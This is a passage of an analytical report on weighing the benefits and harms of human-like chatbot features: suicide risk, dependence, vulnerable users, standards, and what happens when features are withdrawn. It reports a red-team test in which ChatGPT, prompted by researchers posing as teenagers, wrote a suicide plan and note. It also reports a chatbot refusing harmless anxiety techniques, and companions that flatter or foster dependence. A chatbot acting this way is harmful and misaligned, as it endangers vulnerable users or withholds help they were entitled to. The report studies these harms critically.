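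Large numbers of users also mean that some people will die by suicide soon after using a chatbot, purely by coincidence. At the assumed background rate of 100 suicides per million people a year, 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die by suicide annually even if it had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have talked to it in their last weeks. Chatbot use before a death is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, and what the chatbot said to the person is much better evidence.

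Showing that a human-like feature caused a particular death requires showing that the person would probably have lived without that feature. In Rottenberg's case, a less approachable chatbot might have led her to tell a friend. She might also have told no one, or having somewhere to talk might have delayed her death. Knowing that she confided in ChatGPT doesn't establish which of these is right, or whether its human-like manner made a difference.

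To better establish cause across many people, researchers could compare users who had a crisis with similar users who didn't, and check whether the first group had been more exposed to a particular feature beforehand. Epidemiologists often study rare diseases this way because they can start from the few known cases instead of waiting for cases to appear in a trial. The researchers would need both medical records and chat histories, and they would have to account for the possibility that people who are already unwell may choose more affectionate settings.

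A company could also release a feature to a random subset of users and compare how often people with and without it show early warning signs, which are much more common than deaths. If about 1,500 users per million show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, comparing one million people with the feature to one million without it could detect a change of about 10%. A company of OpenAI's size could realistically run this experiment.

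The experiment's result would be hard to interpret, because a warm chatbot may lead people to talk about suicidal thoughts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The detectors would then flag more signs of risk even if nobody was in more danger. The researchers could partly deal with this by giving random samples of both groups the same confidential survey outside the chatbot. Phang and colleagues think companies should run experiments on emotional wellbeing only with people who have been told and have agreed to take part. They are right, but the volunteers may be less isolated than the users companies are most worried about.

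The case that a human-like feature causes harm would be strong if conversation records showed how the harm happened, people randomly given the feature had higher rates of harm, and those rates fell after the developer changed the feature. Researchers have some evidence from randomized experiments for dependence, but most of the public evidence for suicide and psychosis still comes from conversation records.

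### Vulnerability as a multiplier

The same feature can be much more dangerous for some people than for others. A developer can represent this by multiplying the risk:

risk for a vulnerable group = risk for other users × multiplier

Suppose that 5% of the invented app's million users are vulnerable, with 20 times other users' risk of a crisis from "I missed you". If the greeting causes ten crises in all, about five will occur among the 50,000 vulnerable users and five among the other 950,000. The risk is then about 100 per million for vulnerable users and 5 per million for everyone else. The milder greeting causes two crises overall, so its average risk of 2 per million is below the ceiling of 5 per million. But if the multiplier were the same, the risk to vulnerable users would be about 20 per million, which is above the ceiling.

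Nobody has measured these multipliers well, but there are good reasons to expect the one for age to be above 1. Neugnot-Cerioli explains that the brain regions that respond to reward and emotion mature earlier than those that control impulses. Teenagers can reason well in calm situations but take more risks when feelings or social approval are involved, and a chatbot that acts like an affectionate friend involves both. In a British survey that Neugnot-Cerioli cites, 35% of 9- to 17-year-olds who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among those with special educational needs or health conditions that required professional help. These figures show which children are likely to feel a bond, but they don't measure harm. Kirk and colleagues' trials included only adults, so their estimates may be too low for teenagers.

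Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start of the MIT–OpenAI trial used more emotional language with the chatbot and had worse outcomes at the end. Part of this is expected, because people who are lonely in the first week tend to be lonely in the fourth. To show that loneliness increases the harm from human-like features, researchers would have to find that a human-like version harms lonely people more than a plain version does, and that this difference is larger for them than for others.

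However, among people who began the trial with high emotional dependence or problematic use, those who got the engaging voice improved more than those who got text. This result comes from one part of the sample and needs to be replicated, but a developer should not assume that the plainest chatbot is always safest for the people who are struggling most. Lonely people may also benefit more from a warm chatbot, so a developer who raises the risk estimate for them also needs to estimate their benefits separately.

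The closest thing to a measured multiplier for mental illness comes from the warmth experiment, in which the increase in errors was 1.6 times as large when users said they were sad. Sadness is not an illness, and a person with depression or psychosis may also be less able to notice a bad answer or have nobody to check it with. If so, the multiplier for actual harm would be larger than 1.6. Kirk and colleagues similarly warn that their own results, which come from the general population, may miss serious harm to vulnerable people.

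Developers should be careful about combining risk multipliers. If being a teenager tripled the risk, loneliness multiplied it by five and depression by ten, a lonely and depressed teenager would appear to face 150 times the usual risk. That would be right only if the three factors worked independently, but depression often makes people lonely. Xu and colleagues add that people are more vulnerable to some harms than to others. Someone may be quick to spot a false claim but easily become attached to a chatbot, so using the same multiplier for every harm would make it too high for some harms and too low for others.

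Xu and colleagues also describe "pathogenic" vulnerability, which an attempt to help creates or worsens. A chatbot that comforts a widower every evening may give him less reason to call his friends, and after six months he may be more vulnerable than when he started. The feature itself can therefore increase the multiplier, and a trial that measured vulnerability only on the first day would miss this.

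The mix of users can change too. If the developer advertised the invented app to lonely people and the share of vulnerable users grew from 5% to 20%, the same "I missed you" message would cause about 25 crises per million users instead of ten, and would then do more harm than good.

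## Whether one method can serve every product and user

Akbulut and colleagues doubted that any standard analysis could cover every product. Others have since standardised parts of the task, such as how to count a chatbot's human-like behaviours or how a chatbot in a school may refer to itself. Their work gives a better idea of which parts different products can share.

### Different products, cues and users

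The effect of a human name and a chatty style depends on the product. In a bank's chatbot, they may affect how risky people think its investment advice is. In a French tutor, a waiter called Luc who says "I recommend the soup" is part of the exercise. In a companion app, people come to talk to a character with a name. A developer who measured the effect in one of these products would learn little about the other two.

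Cues also change each other's effects, so a developer can't just add those effects up. Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl (2021) divided cues into identity cues such as a name, verbal cues such as small talk, and non-verbal cues such as emoticons and typing indicators. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, they found that non-verbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human-like, but made it seem more human-like when combined with identity or verbal cues. Testing a typing indicator alone could therefore mislead a developer about its effect in a chatbot that also has a name or makes small talk.

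The financial advice experiment by Reani and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its eight versions combined a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot number, and human-like or machine-like writing. The version with all three human-like cues scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness, on a seven-point scale, than the version with none. But the version with the human photo and name and machine-like writing scored slightly lower than the version with none. That drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the photo and name had any effect without the human-like writing. A standard that gave each cue a fixed number of points would count the photo and name even when they had no apparent effect.

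Users differ even more than designs do. Differences between the eight versions of the adviser explained less than 2% of the variation in how human-like people found it. Novices and people who knew finance well reacted in opposite ways. Results also varied between countries in the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. A 45-year-old may shrug off a chatbot's "I'm so proud of you", but it could mean a great deal to a 13-year-old who has just fallen out with a best friend.

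### Long conversations, missing units and open-ended assistants

Many tests score one reply at a time, but some harm takes much longer to appear. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. They got ChatGPT to explain self-harm within two minutes, and after 65 minutes it wrote a suicide plan and a note. The researchers were trying to get bad replies, so this doesn't show how often ordinary teenagers receive them. But a test that stopped after one reply would have missed the plan and the note, and even an hour is far too short to observe dependence.

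Benefits and harms also have no common unit. Suppose a chatbot tutor's friendly manner raises a pupil's maths mark by one grade, but the pupil stops asking classmates for help. There is no agreed way to subtract that harm from the benefit. Health economists partly solve this problem with the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is, which lets them compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug. A spell of depression fits that measure reasonably well, but a maths grade or a lost friendship doesn't, so two honest developers could follow the same steps and reach totals that nobody can compare.

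It is also hard to know in advance what people will use a general-purpose assistant for. Goutbeek points out that many people who come to rely on one as a friend, therapist or partner started with productivity tasks. Someone who first asks for help with a spreadsheet may want to talk about a divorce later that week.

Other people can also put a model in a setting its developer never considered. Leonardo Borges, who co-wrote *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, used Anthropic's Claude to build a personal agent called Liv, gave it a phone number and added it to group chats with friends. One friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. She hadn't built or configured Liv, and Anthropic could hardly have considered her when analyzing Claude.

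### Measuring human-like behaviour

Developers can more easily share a measure of how chatbots behave than a measure of how much that behaviour benefits users. The multi-turn test by Ibrahim and colleagues covers fourteen behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, claims about inner states, and attempts to build a relationship. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and had a model adapt each one to eight scenarios, two each on friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. In one version, the question about childhood comes from someone who feels burnt out and misses a time when life was easier.

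Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user for five turns, without trying to trick the chatbot. Three other models judged every reply, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two found it. The researchers counted first-person pronouns directly.

The test produces a profile of the fourteen behaviours instead of a single score. Ibrahim and colleagues advise against treating all the behaviours alike, because saying "I" is fairly innocuous, while affirming a false belief could reinforce a delusion. That seems right, but it means the test can't determine whether a chatbot is acceptable.

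The researchers checked the method in several ways. People who read a sample of the conversations rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots under test. Agreement between the judging models and human raters was about as high as agreement among the human raters. In the experiment with 1,101 people, the researchers used instructions to create a more human-like and a less human-like version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. After chats of 10 to 20 minutes, the more human-like version scored 4.0 out of 5 and the other scored 3.25. Participants who had used the more human-like version were more likely to write about the chatbot as if it were a person when they described it in their own words.

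This is good evidence that the test as a whole predicts how human-like a chatbot will seem. But the instructions changed many behaviours at once, so the evidence doesn't show which of them matter most. The researchers also measured impressions, not harm. A high score means a chatbot seems human, which may be fine in a language exercise.

Whole conversations are worth testing partly because a chatbot that had shown one human-like behaviour was more likely to show another in its next reply, especially if the first was a rarer kind, such as a claim to have a body. Five turns are too few to show where this leads over several weeks. The researchers also used mainly one type of simulated user, and they acknowledge that the work focuses on English and on Western contexts. Developers can run the released version for longer and change the simulated user, for example to a lonely teenager, but they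 would need to share their simulated users to keep their results comparable.

### A catalogue of psychological harms

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 adults who had experienced mental health problems and said a chatbot had affected them badly. From 290 usable accounts, about 70% of them involving ChatGPT, they listed 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts. The behaviours include flattery, misinformation and emotional insensitivity. The impacts include distress, emotional attachment and withdrawal from other people. The contexts include past trauma, low income and using a chatbot for company.

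The list shows why making chatbots less human-like can't be the goal for every product. In it, human-like replies are a problem for people who wanted companionship, but machine-like replies are a problem for people who wanted advice about their lives. One participant asked for techniques to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot refused without properly explaining why, which made the anxiety worse.

The researchers also combined survey responses into short stories about invented users. In two of them, a chatbot makes a harmful suggestion. John, who is restless but coping, comes away trusting the chatbot less. Leah, who is struggling with her body image, comes to physical harm after it tells her to "regain discipline". A developer who scored only the chatbot's behaviour would treat these two cases as the same. In two other stories, different behaviours have the same effect. Jane feels that the chatbot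 doesn't see her as an individual when it refuses her request, and Raj feels the same when a chatbot uses persuasion on him.

The 19 behaviours, 21 impacts and 15 contexts make 5,985 possible combinations, far more than 290 accounts could cover. The survey also can't show how likely any combination is, because the researchers recruited only people who had already had a bad experience. About half of the accounts described interference with daily life, but that doesn't mean half of all users experience it. The list is therefore most useful near the start of an analysis, when a developer is working out what could go wrong and for whom, but it can't supply the numbers needed later.

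### Standards for medical devices and simulated empathy

Makers of medical devices already use one procedure, the international standard ISO 14971, for everything from bandages to implantable defibrillators, with more work for riskier devices, according to MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. But each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that these criteria follow a policy set by the company's top management, and that the policy must take account of regulations.

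The Johner Institute, a consultancy, divides this into two levels, a policy for all of a company's products and criteria for each product. In one of its examples, the policy forbids any device that could cause catastrophic harm such as death, although this might prevent the company from selling some devices. A company's standard procedure can therefore include a rule that excludes certain products.

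Chatbot developers could adopt much of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. A developer could write down its criteria before a trial, so that it couldn't change them after a disappointing result. Manufacturers can compare benefits with each remaining risk or with all of them together, according to a specialist quoted in Criterion Edge's *Risk Benefit Analysis and Residual Risk Are Key Components of ISO 14971:2019*, so a chatbot developer could likewise weigh the combined risk of a voice, a memory and an affectionate greeting. The standard also leaves out business risks, so a developer who followed it couldn't defend a feature by pointing to the subscriptions that would be lost without it.

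The main difference is that a defibrillator has one purpose and a medical benefit doctors can measure, while the maker of a general-purpose assistant doesn't know whether the next user wants a recipe or a confidant. Regulators also review many medical devices before sale, whereas a company that sets lenient criteria for a chatbot may never have to defend them.

The engineering association IEEE has written standards closer to the subject. IEEE 7014, published in June 2024, covers technology that detects, responds to or simulates emotions. In February 2026, IEEE approved an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI marketed under terms such as companions, assistants, co-pilots and agents (IEEE, 2026). Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* describes 29 recommendations that apply from a product's first concept until the company retires it.

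McStay, who chaired the group behind the extension, explains that it distinguishes weak empathy from strong empathy. Weak empathy means detecting a feeling and responding to it, while strong empathy includes feeling something oneself. Chatbots have only the weak kind, and the standard identifies the central harm as users confusing the two. Its remedies include explaining weak empathy to new users, repeating the explanation in long sessions, marking replies that simulate support, and watching for early signs of dependence.

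Companion apps and office assistants could both adopt these measures, but the effects may differ. A repeated explanation is a minor nuisance to an office worker, but it might make an isolated person lonelier, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear reminders in general could. McStay also concedes that a standard has little effect until regulators refer to it in their own rules.

### Ratings modelled on car crash tests

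Goutbeek, of the European Policy Centre think tank, proposes that an independent body test AI companions and publish ratings. This would include assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them for emotional support. The proposal is based on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars and rated them with stars since 1997. Before then, European law required only a basic frontal crash test, and buyers could hardly compare cars for safety.

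Euro NCAP can't ban a car, but its ratings affect what people buy. After the Rover 100 received one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Goutbeek cites research in which five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. Part of this difference may exist because careful drivers are more likely to buy five-star cars, but the ratings clearly give buyers some information about real crashes.

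The proposed body would test how chatbots respond to a crisis, whether they flatter users or make them feel guilty about leaving, and whether their safeguards weaken in long sessions or in particular languages. Goutbeek also wants the law to stop companies from obstructing the testers and to require companies to show consumers the results, like the energy labels on fridges. These results would be more useful than Peter, West and Riemer's proposed rating of how human-like a system is, because a very human-like chatbot may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

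The comparison with cars is imperfect because chatbot tests cannot yet predict harm to users. Engineers know a good deal about how the forces on a crash-test dummy relate to injuries in people. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is the simulated users of Ibrahim and colleagues, which so far predict only how human-like a chatbot will seem to people. For now, star ratings would measure a chatbot's conduct rather than its effect on users. They would still be useful for clearly bad conduct, such as encouraging suicide, but much less informative about warmth or memory.

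Unlike a car, which mostly stays as it was sold, a chatbot can change the week after its test. A single star rating would also hide important differences in how it treats different users. Goutbeek describes how a model might agree too readily with lonely users who want validation, yet stay balanced with people who ask factual questions. Separate ratings for children, emotional conversations and each major language would be harder to read, but a parent could learn far more from them.

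### Rules for schools in England

A standard can be much more specific when it covers one sector. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out what the UK government expects of AI products in English schools and colleges. Under this standard, products should not imply that they have emotions, consciousness or personhood. A chatbot should use phrases such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" rather than "I think", and avoid names and avatars that suggest a person. The exception is role-play with a time limit and a teaching purpose, so a chatbot could still play Luc the waiter in a French lesson.

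The standards cover behaviour as well as appearance. Products should not flatter pupils, make them feel guilty or respond differently when pupils try to leave. They should remember only what is relevant to learning or monitoring, and end sessions at a time limit that pupils can't override. They should also report each pupil's use to teachers and alert the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection, to signs of emotional dependence.

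In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said that machines which mimic social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. The rule against a system saying "I" goes further than the evidence, since Ibrahim and colleagues consider first-person pronouns fairly innocuous, and the name "David" made no difference by itself in the experiment by Reani and colleagues. But the rule does little harm, because a pupil can learn fractions without the system calling itself "I".

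These rules would be hard to apply to other products. A school knows roughly how old its users are and what they should be doing, and it has adults who can read the reports. Adults who use companion apps have no safeguarding lead, and most would object to having one.

Even the right response to distress may depend on the setting. The Department for Education wants products to answer distressed pupils in "non-validating" language and always direct them to human help. When Chandra and colleagues held workshops with seven people who had experience of mental health problems, participants wanted chatbots to begin with validation and compassion. The two are compatible if the Department means only that a chatbot shouldn't endorse a harmful belief. If it means that a chatbot shouldn't acknowledge feelings, they conflict, and the Department's advice makes more sense for a pupil with a teacher nearby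 than for an adult alone at 3 a.m.

A sector standard also needs interpretation. The University of Oxford is developing a resource with the Department and, in its *Call for Submissions*, is asking for examples of what the school standards mean in practice. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspects that many of the tools schools are trying or using don't yet meet those standards.

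### A shared procedure with local decisions

As a compromise, all developers could follow the same steps and use the same tests, but decide whether to include a feature based on the product and its users. The table applies this approach to a chatbot that has a human name and talks about its own feelings. The decisions in the table are only plausible examples.

| Product | Benefit to measure | Harm to measure | Plausible decision |
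|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's adviser | Better financial choices | Acting on bad advice | Drop the feelings, perhaps keep the name |
| French tutor for pupils | Better spoken French | Emotional dependence | Allow both during role-play only |
| Companion for adults | Less loneliness after several weeks | Dependence, guilt, crises | Keep the name, test each claim of feeling |

The compromise works well here because each product has a main purpose. For a general-purpose assistant, the decision would have to depend on the conversation. Goutbeek similarly suggests that legal duties should depend on how people use a system rather than how the company markets it. Companies that didn't want those duties would have to actively discourage people from using the system for their health.

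An assistant could, for example, joke freely about a spreadsheet but stop claiming feelings once the user began to confide in it. It would have to recognise when this happened, and the company would have to examine very private conversations to check that it did. But if the assistant also became formal when someone mentioned a divorce, its reply would be the machine-like kind that people complained about in the survey by Chandra and colleagues. It would do better to stay attentive and stop only the false claims about feelings.

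Critics can object that local decisions let developers choose lenient assumptions. In the invented app, "I missed you" gives 200,000 units of comfort, makes 20,000 people feel guilty and causes ten crises. If one developer counts each case of guilt as 2 units and each crisis as 1,000, the net benefit is +150,000. Another developer, following the same procedure with the same data, counts guilt as 8 units and a crisis as 10,000, and gets −60,000. A developer could also get a more favorable result by running a shorter trial, or by reporting results for the average user and leaving out those for lonely users.

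According to Technology and Society, the working group for the IEEE 7014 standard didn't want to prescribe one set of ethics for all circumstances, but worried that companies could use guidance that was too open for "ethical whitewashing". It therefore combined fixed guidance with tools for self-assessment.

Defenders of the compromise can likewise standardize the assumptions that are easiest to abuse. A shared standard could set a minimum value for each severe harm and a minimum length for trials. It could also require separate results for children and lonely people, and a comparison with the closest less human-like alternative. If the minimum harm values were those from the original example, the lenient developer's result would fall to +50,000, and the milder greeting would again have the better result. Developers could still argue for different values, but they would have to publish their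 reasons.

Someone other than the developer can also make the local decision. The Department for Education set the limits for English schools, and a financial regulator could do so for banks. This answers the objection fairly well in sectors that have such a body, but much less well for general-purpose assistants, which people use in every sector. The minimum values also make procedure and decision harder to separate, because whoever sets the value of a crisis has already decided part of every case.

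## What happens when a human-like feature is removed

A developer may learn that a feature is harmful only after thousands of people have come to rely on it. Exclusion rules are based on the assumption that removing the feature will reduce harm. This is reasonable for people who have never used it, but people attached to a chatbot may grieve when it changes, or move to a product with fewer safeguards. Since 2023, Replika, OpenAI and Character.AI have each taken a human-like chatbot or feature away from established users.

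### Replika and erotic role-play

Replika's paying users could flirt and have sexual conversations with their companions. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions now responded to flirting with "let's change the subject", and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let anyone who had joined before 1 February restore their original companion.

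*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the month before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. People were posting more overall, but the share of posts that were negative also rose by about 11 percentage points, which did not happen over the same weeks in 2022. Posts that mentioned mental health problems, with phrases such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, and in 40 of them the user linked the sadness to losing their Replika completely.

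This is good evidence that the change upset people, but it can't show how many users suffered, because contented users had little reason to post. It also leaves out anyone who benefited. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes Replika users who wanted companionship or someone to talk to about their problems, but received unsolicited sexual content. Removing erotic role-play probably spared some people this, but nobody measured how many.

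The researchers also asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn the loss of various things. Their ratings averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through official forums, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

### OpenAI and GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent a small and vocal group. The reaction extended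 beyond English speakers, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning".

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that users could adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. That share amounts to 100,000 people in every 100 million.

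Users protested again despite the notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an adequate replacement.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. The posts suggest it was some of each. Lai also found that people who mentioned losing their choice of model were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28% versus 15%), but no more likely to use the language of grief. Some of the anger may therefore have been about how OpenAI made the change.

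Users seem to have reacted worse to Replika's change than to OpenAI's. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which Replika users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health than OpenAI users. In both groups, these signs were more common among people who described the chatbot as a partner.

Distress at a removal can also reveal existing dependence. A ChatGPT user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described the August change as a shock and worried about "how dependent I am emotionally on GPT". Such distress is a harm of removing the model, but it also gives reason to doubt that leaving people dependent on it was harmless.

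### Character.AI and its teenage users

Facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. The company first limited them to two hours of chat a day. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

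KnowTechie reports both anger and relief on the company's Reddit forum. One user was mad about the ban but happy that their addiction might finally end. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. These users felt guilt, grief or distress even when they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers want companies to give people technical and emotional support for leaving.

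Nobody has published figures on where Character.AI's teenagers went, and some may never have left. A day after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's enforcement as weak and cites anecdotal reports that young people still get in. A teenager who gives a false age could end up in the adult version, with fewer protections than before.

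An earlier study gives some reason to expect that restrictions reduce heavy use. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who left Character.AI because they found it too censored. One had spent over ten hours a day on the app, but thought it "lost its spark" after the company banned violent content. Teenagers who leave one app may still use other chatbots, though.

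### Early effects of China's rules

Within two weeks of China's rules on emotional companions taking effect in July 2026, the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they were suspending customised AI agents, according to *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026). The agents included virtual romantic partners, recreations of dead people and chatbots built around particular characters.

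The suspensions appear to go further than required, since the rules still allow adults to have virtual partners. Companies may have found it easier to drop the agents than to monitor every user for signs of dependence. The rules have reduced the supply of companions on large platforms, but no one has yet published measurements of whether users are better off or have gone elsewhere.

### Thirty changes compared

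*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 changes to AI companions, including the three Western cases above. Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the changes, the researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for unrelated shifts in mood.

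After an average change, the odds that a post contained signs of anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds of suicidal language by about 11%. When a company removed something that users needed to continue the relationship, such as a particular model, the odds of suicidal language rose by a further 46%. When the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, the odds of signs of loneliness rose by a further 49%.

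That extra loneliness fell by about 4% a day, so it would have disappeared after about ten days. The researchers found no similar decline in the extra suicidal language during the two weeks.

These figures describe what people wrote, not how many became ill. Except where users lost access altogether, the researchers included only changes with a documented negative reaction, so the average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. It is also hard to explain why the words people used about grief were more positive after the most disruptive changes. The study is better evidence that the type of change matters than of how much it matters.

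### Where users go

Some users rebuild their companions elsewhere. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 people who used Soulmate, a companion app that closed with about a week's notice. Many described the loss as a kind of death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. People interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Le Chat, Gemini and a locally run model. One said the companion on Grok was "maybe a little less poetic".

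Restrictions can also lead users to switch to products with fewer limits. *Technically Love* (2026) found Reddit users recommending apps with looser moderation and more freedom for erotic chat. Several people left one platform without giving up AI romance. Xu and colleagues predicted this kind of move.

Other users refuse a substitute. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, and Lai also found few accounts of people switching to one. Lai suggests that many users saw their companion as inseparable from that model. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people who felt close to a voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. But a campaign to save GPT-4o attracts people who want it back, so people who quietly switched would not appear in its posts.

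| Claim about substitution | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Some adults rebuild a companion on another service | Interviews and forum posts, but no reliable rate |
| Some users seek looser moderation after a restriction | Forum posts, but no reliable rate |
| Teenagers still get into Character.AI with a false age | Anecdotes |
| Teenagers who lost Character.AI moved to riskier apps | Conjecture |
| People who switch suffer more harm than if they had stayed | Conjecture |

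The missing numbers could decide whether a removal helps. Suppose the "I missed you" message in the invented app causes ten crises a year, and the developer removes it. If half of the people who would have had those crises move to an app that is three times as dangerous for them, there will be 15 crises instead of ten. In general, removing the message reduces crises only if:

share of at-risk users who move × relative danger of the new app < 1

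The average user's behaviour is a poor guide to that share, because the most attached users may be both most at risk and most determined to find a replacement.

### Withdrawing a feature and never releasing it

People who never use a feature have no companion to mourn or rebuild. They can still download a rival's app, but they have less reason to look for one that replaces a lost companion. A developer who never releases a relationship-seeking chatbot avoids the possible early dependence that Kirk and colleagues found, without taking a companion away from anyone.

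The same decision does more harm after release. Suppose the invented app's figures cover one year and the developer replaces "I missed you" with the milder greeting. The net benefit rises from 50,000 units a year to 150,000. But suppose 20,000 attached users also lose 5 units each because their companion seems to have gone cold, and the change causes six grave crises at 5,000 units each. These harms add up to a one-time loss of 130,000 units.

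net gain from withdrawal = yearly gain × years − harm caused by the change

The change produces a net loss of 30,000 units after the first year but a net gain of 70,000 after the second. Its total benefit exceeds its harm after about 16 months. A developer who looked only at the weeks after the removal, as most of the Reddit studies do, would conclude that the change was a mistake. Launching with the milder greeting would have avoided the 130,000 units of harm.

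The ceiling on catastrophic harm also works differently after release, because every option may exceed it. If the limit is five crises per million users, keeping "I missed you" breaks it with ten crises a year. Replacing it with the milder greeting also breaks the limit in the first year, with six crises from the change and two from the new greeting. The developer then has to choose the option with the fewest crises over time, which is still the milder greeting, with ten crises over two years instead of 20.

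The possibility of a later withdrawal should count against a feature at launch:

value of launching = net benefit while in use − chance of withdrawal × harm caused by withdrawal

Compared with no greeting, "I missed you" gains 50,000 units in its first year. If removing it after that year would lose 130,000 units, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will have to do so, its expected value is −15,000 units. Launching it for a year would be worthwhile only if the chance of removal was below about 38%. A pilot with a fixed end date, explained to users beforehand, could keep the number of attached users small while the developer gathers evidence.

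Companies could misuse this argument by letting attachments form and then claiming that removal would be cruel. But waiting usually makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues recruited Character.AI users who had been on the platform for more than a month, and half had used it for over a year. If new users keep joining and becoming attached, each year of delay increases the harm of a later removal.

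### Gradual withdrawal and notice

A developer can first close the feature to new users and let existing users keep it for a while. This protects new users without taking anything from existing ones. Replika ended up with a similar arrangement in March 2023, when it restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before February. However, existing users who are being harmed remain exposed, so this approach suits a feature that causes mild dependence much better than one that encourages self-harm. A developer should remove a feature that encourages self-harm at once and direct affected users to human help.

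GPT-4o's return gave users about six months to adjust, and OpenAI reported that the vast majority of use moved to newer models. The people who still chose GPT-4o in February were probably among the most attached to it, which may be one reason the second protest was larger. Gradual withdrawal can therefore reduce the number of people who suffer a loss without making it easier for those who still do.

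Letting users restore the old version of a chatbot somewhat reduces the loss they expect to feel after an update. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. If their companion turned cold, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if they could restore the old version, compared with 8 to 16 if nothing had changed. In another experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's language skills raised expected mourning from 14 to 21. People may react differently to a real update, but developers shouldn't assume that users will welcome a change just because it makes the chatbot more capable.

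Evidence on advance notice is mixed. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached people. In their own data, poor communication about a change made no detectable difference to users' immediate reaction, but signs of depression grew faster afterward. They had only 19 changes to compare, so they could easily have missed an effect. Notice is easy to give and lets users save conversations or say goodbye, so it is worth giving unless the feature is too dangerous to leave in place.

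Notice also helps only if users understand what they are losing. OpenAI's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, says that the models remain available through the company's API for software developers. But Wu points out that OpenAI removed the API version closest to the later ChatGPT model on 17 February 2026, leaving a snapshot from November 2024 as the most recent fixed version. Someone rebuilding a companion through the API might therefore have found that it behaved differently.

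*"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends giving users a clear ending, so that they don't wonder whether the companion might return, and steering them towards human contact. The experiment on cold companions suggests that how a feature is removed matters too. Replika's companions kept talking but refused intimacy, which could feel like rejection by a partner. A company could instead explain the change itself, keep the chatbot kind, and let users export their conversations before the feature ends.

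## Whether developers can be trusted to do the weighing

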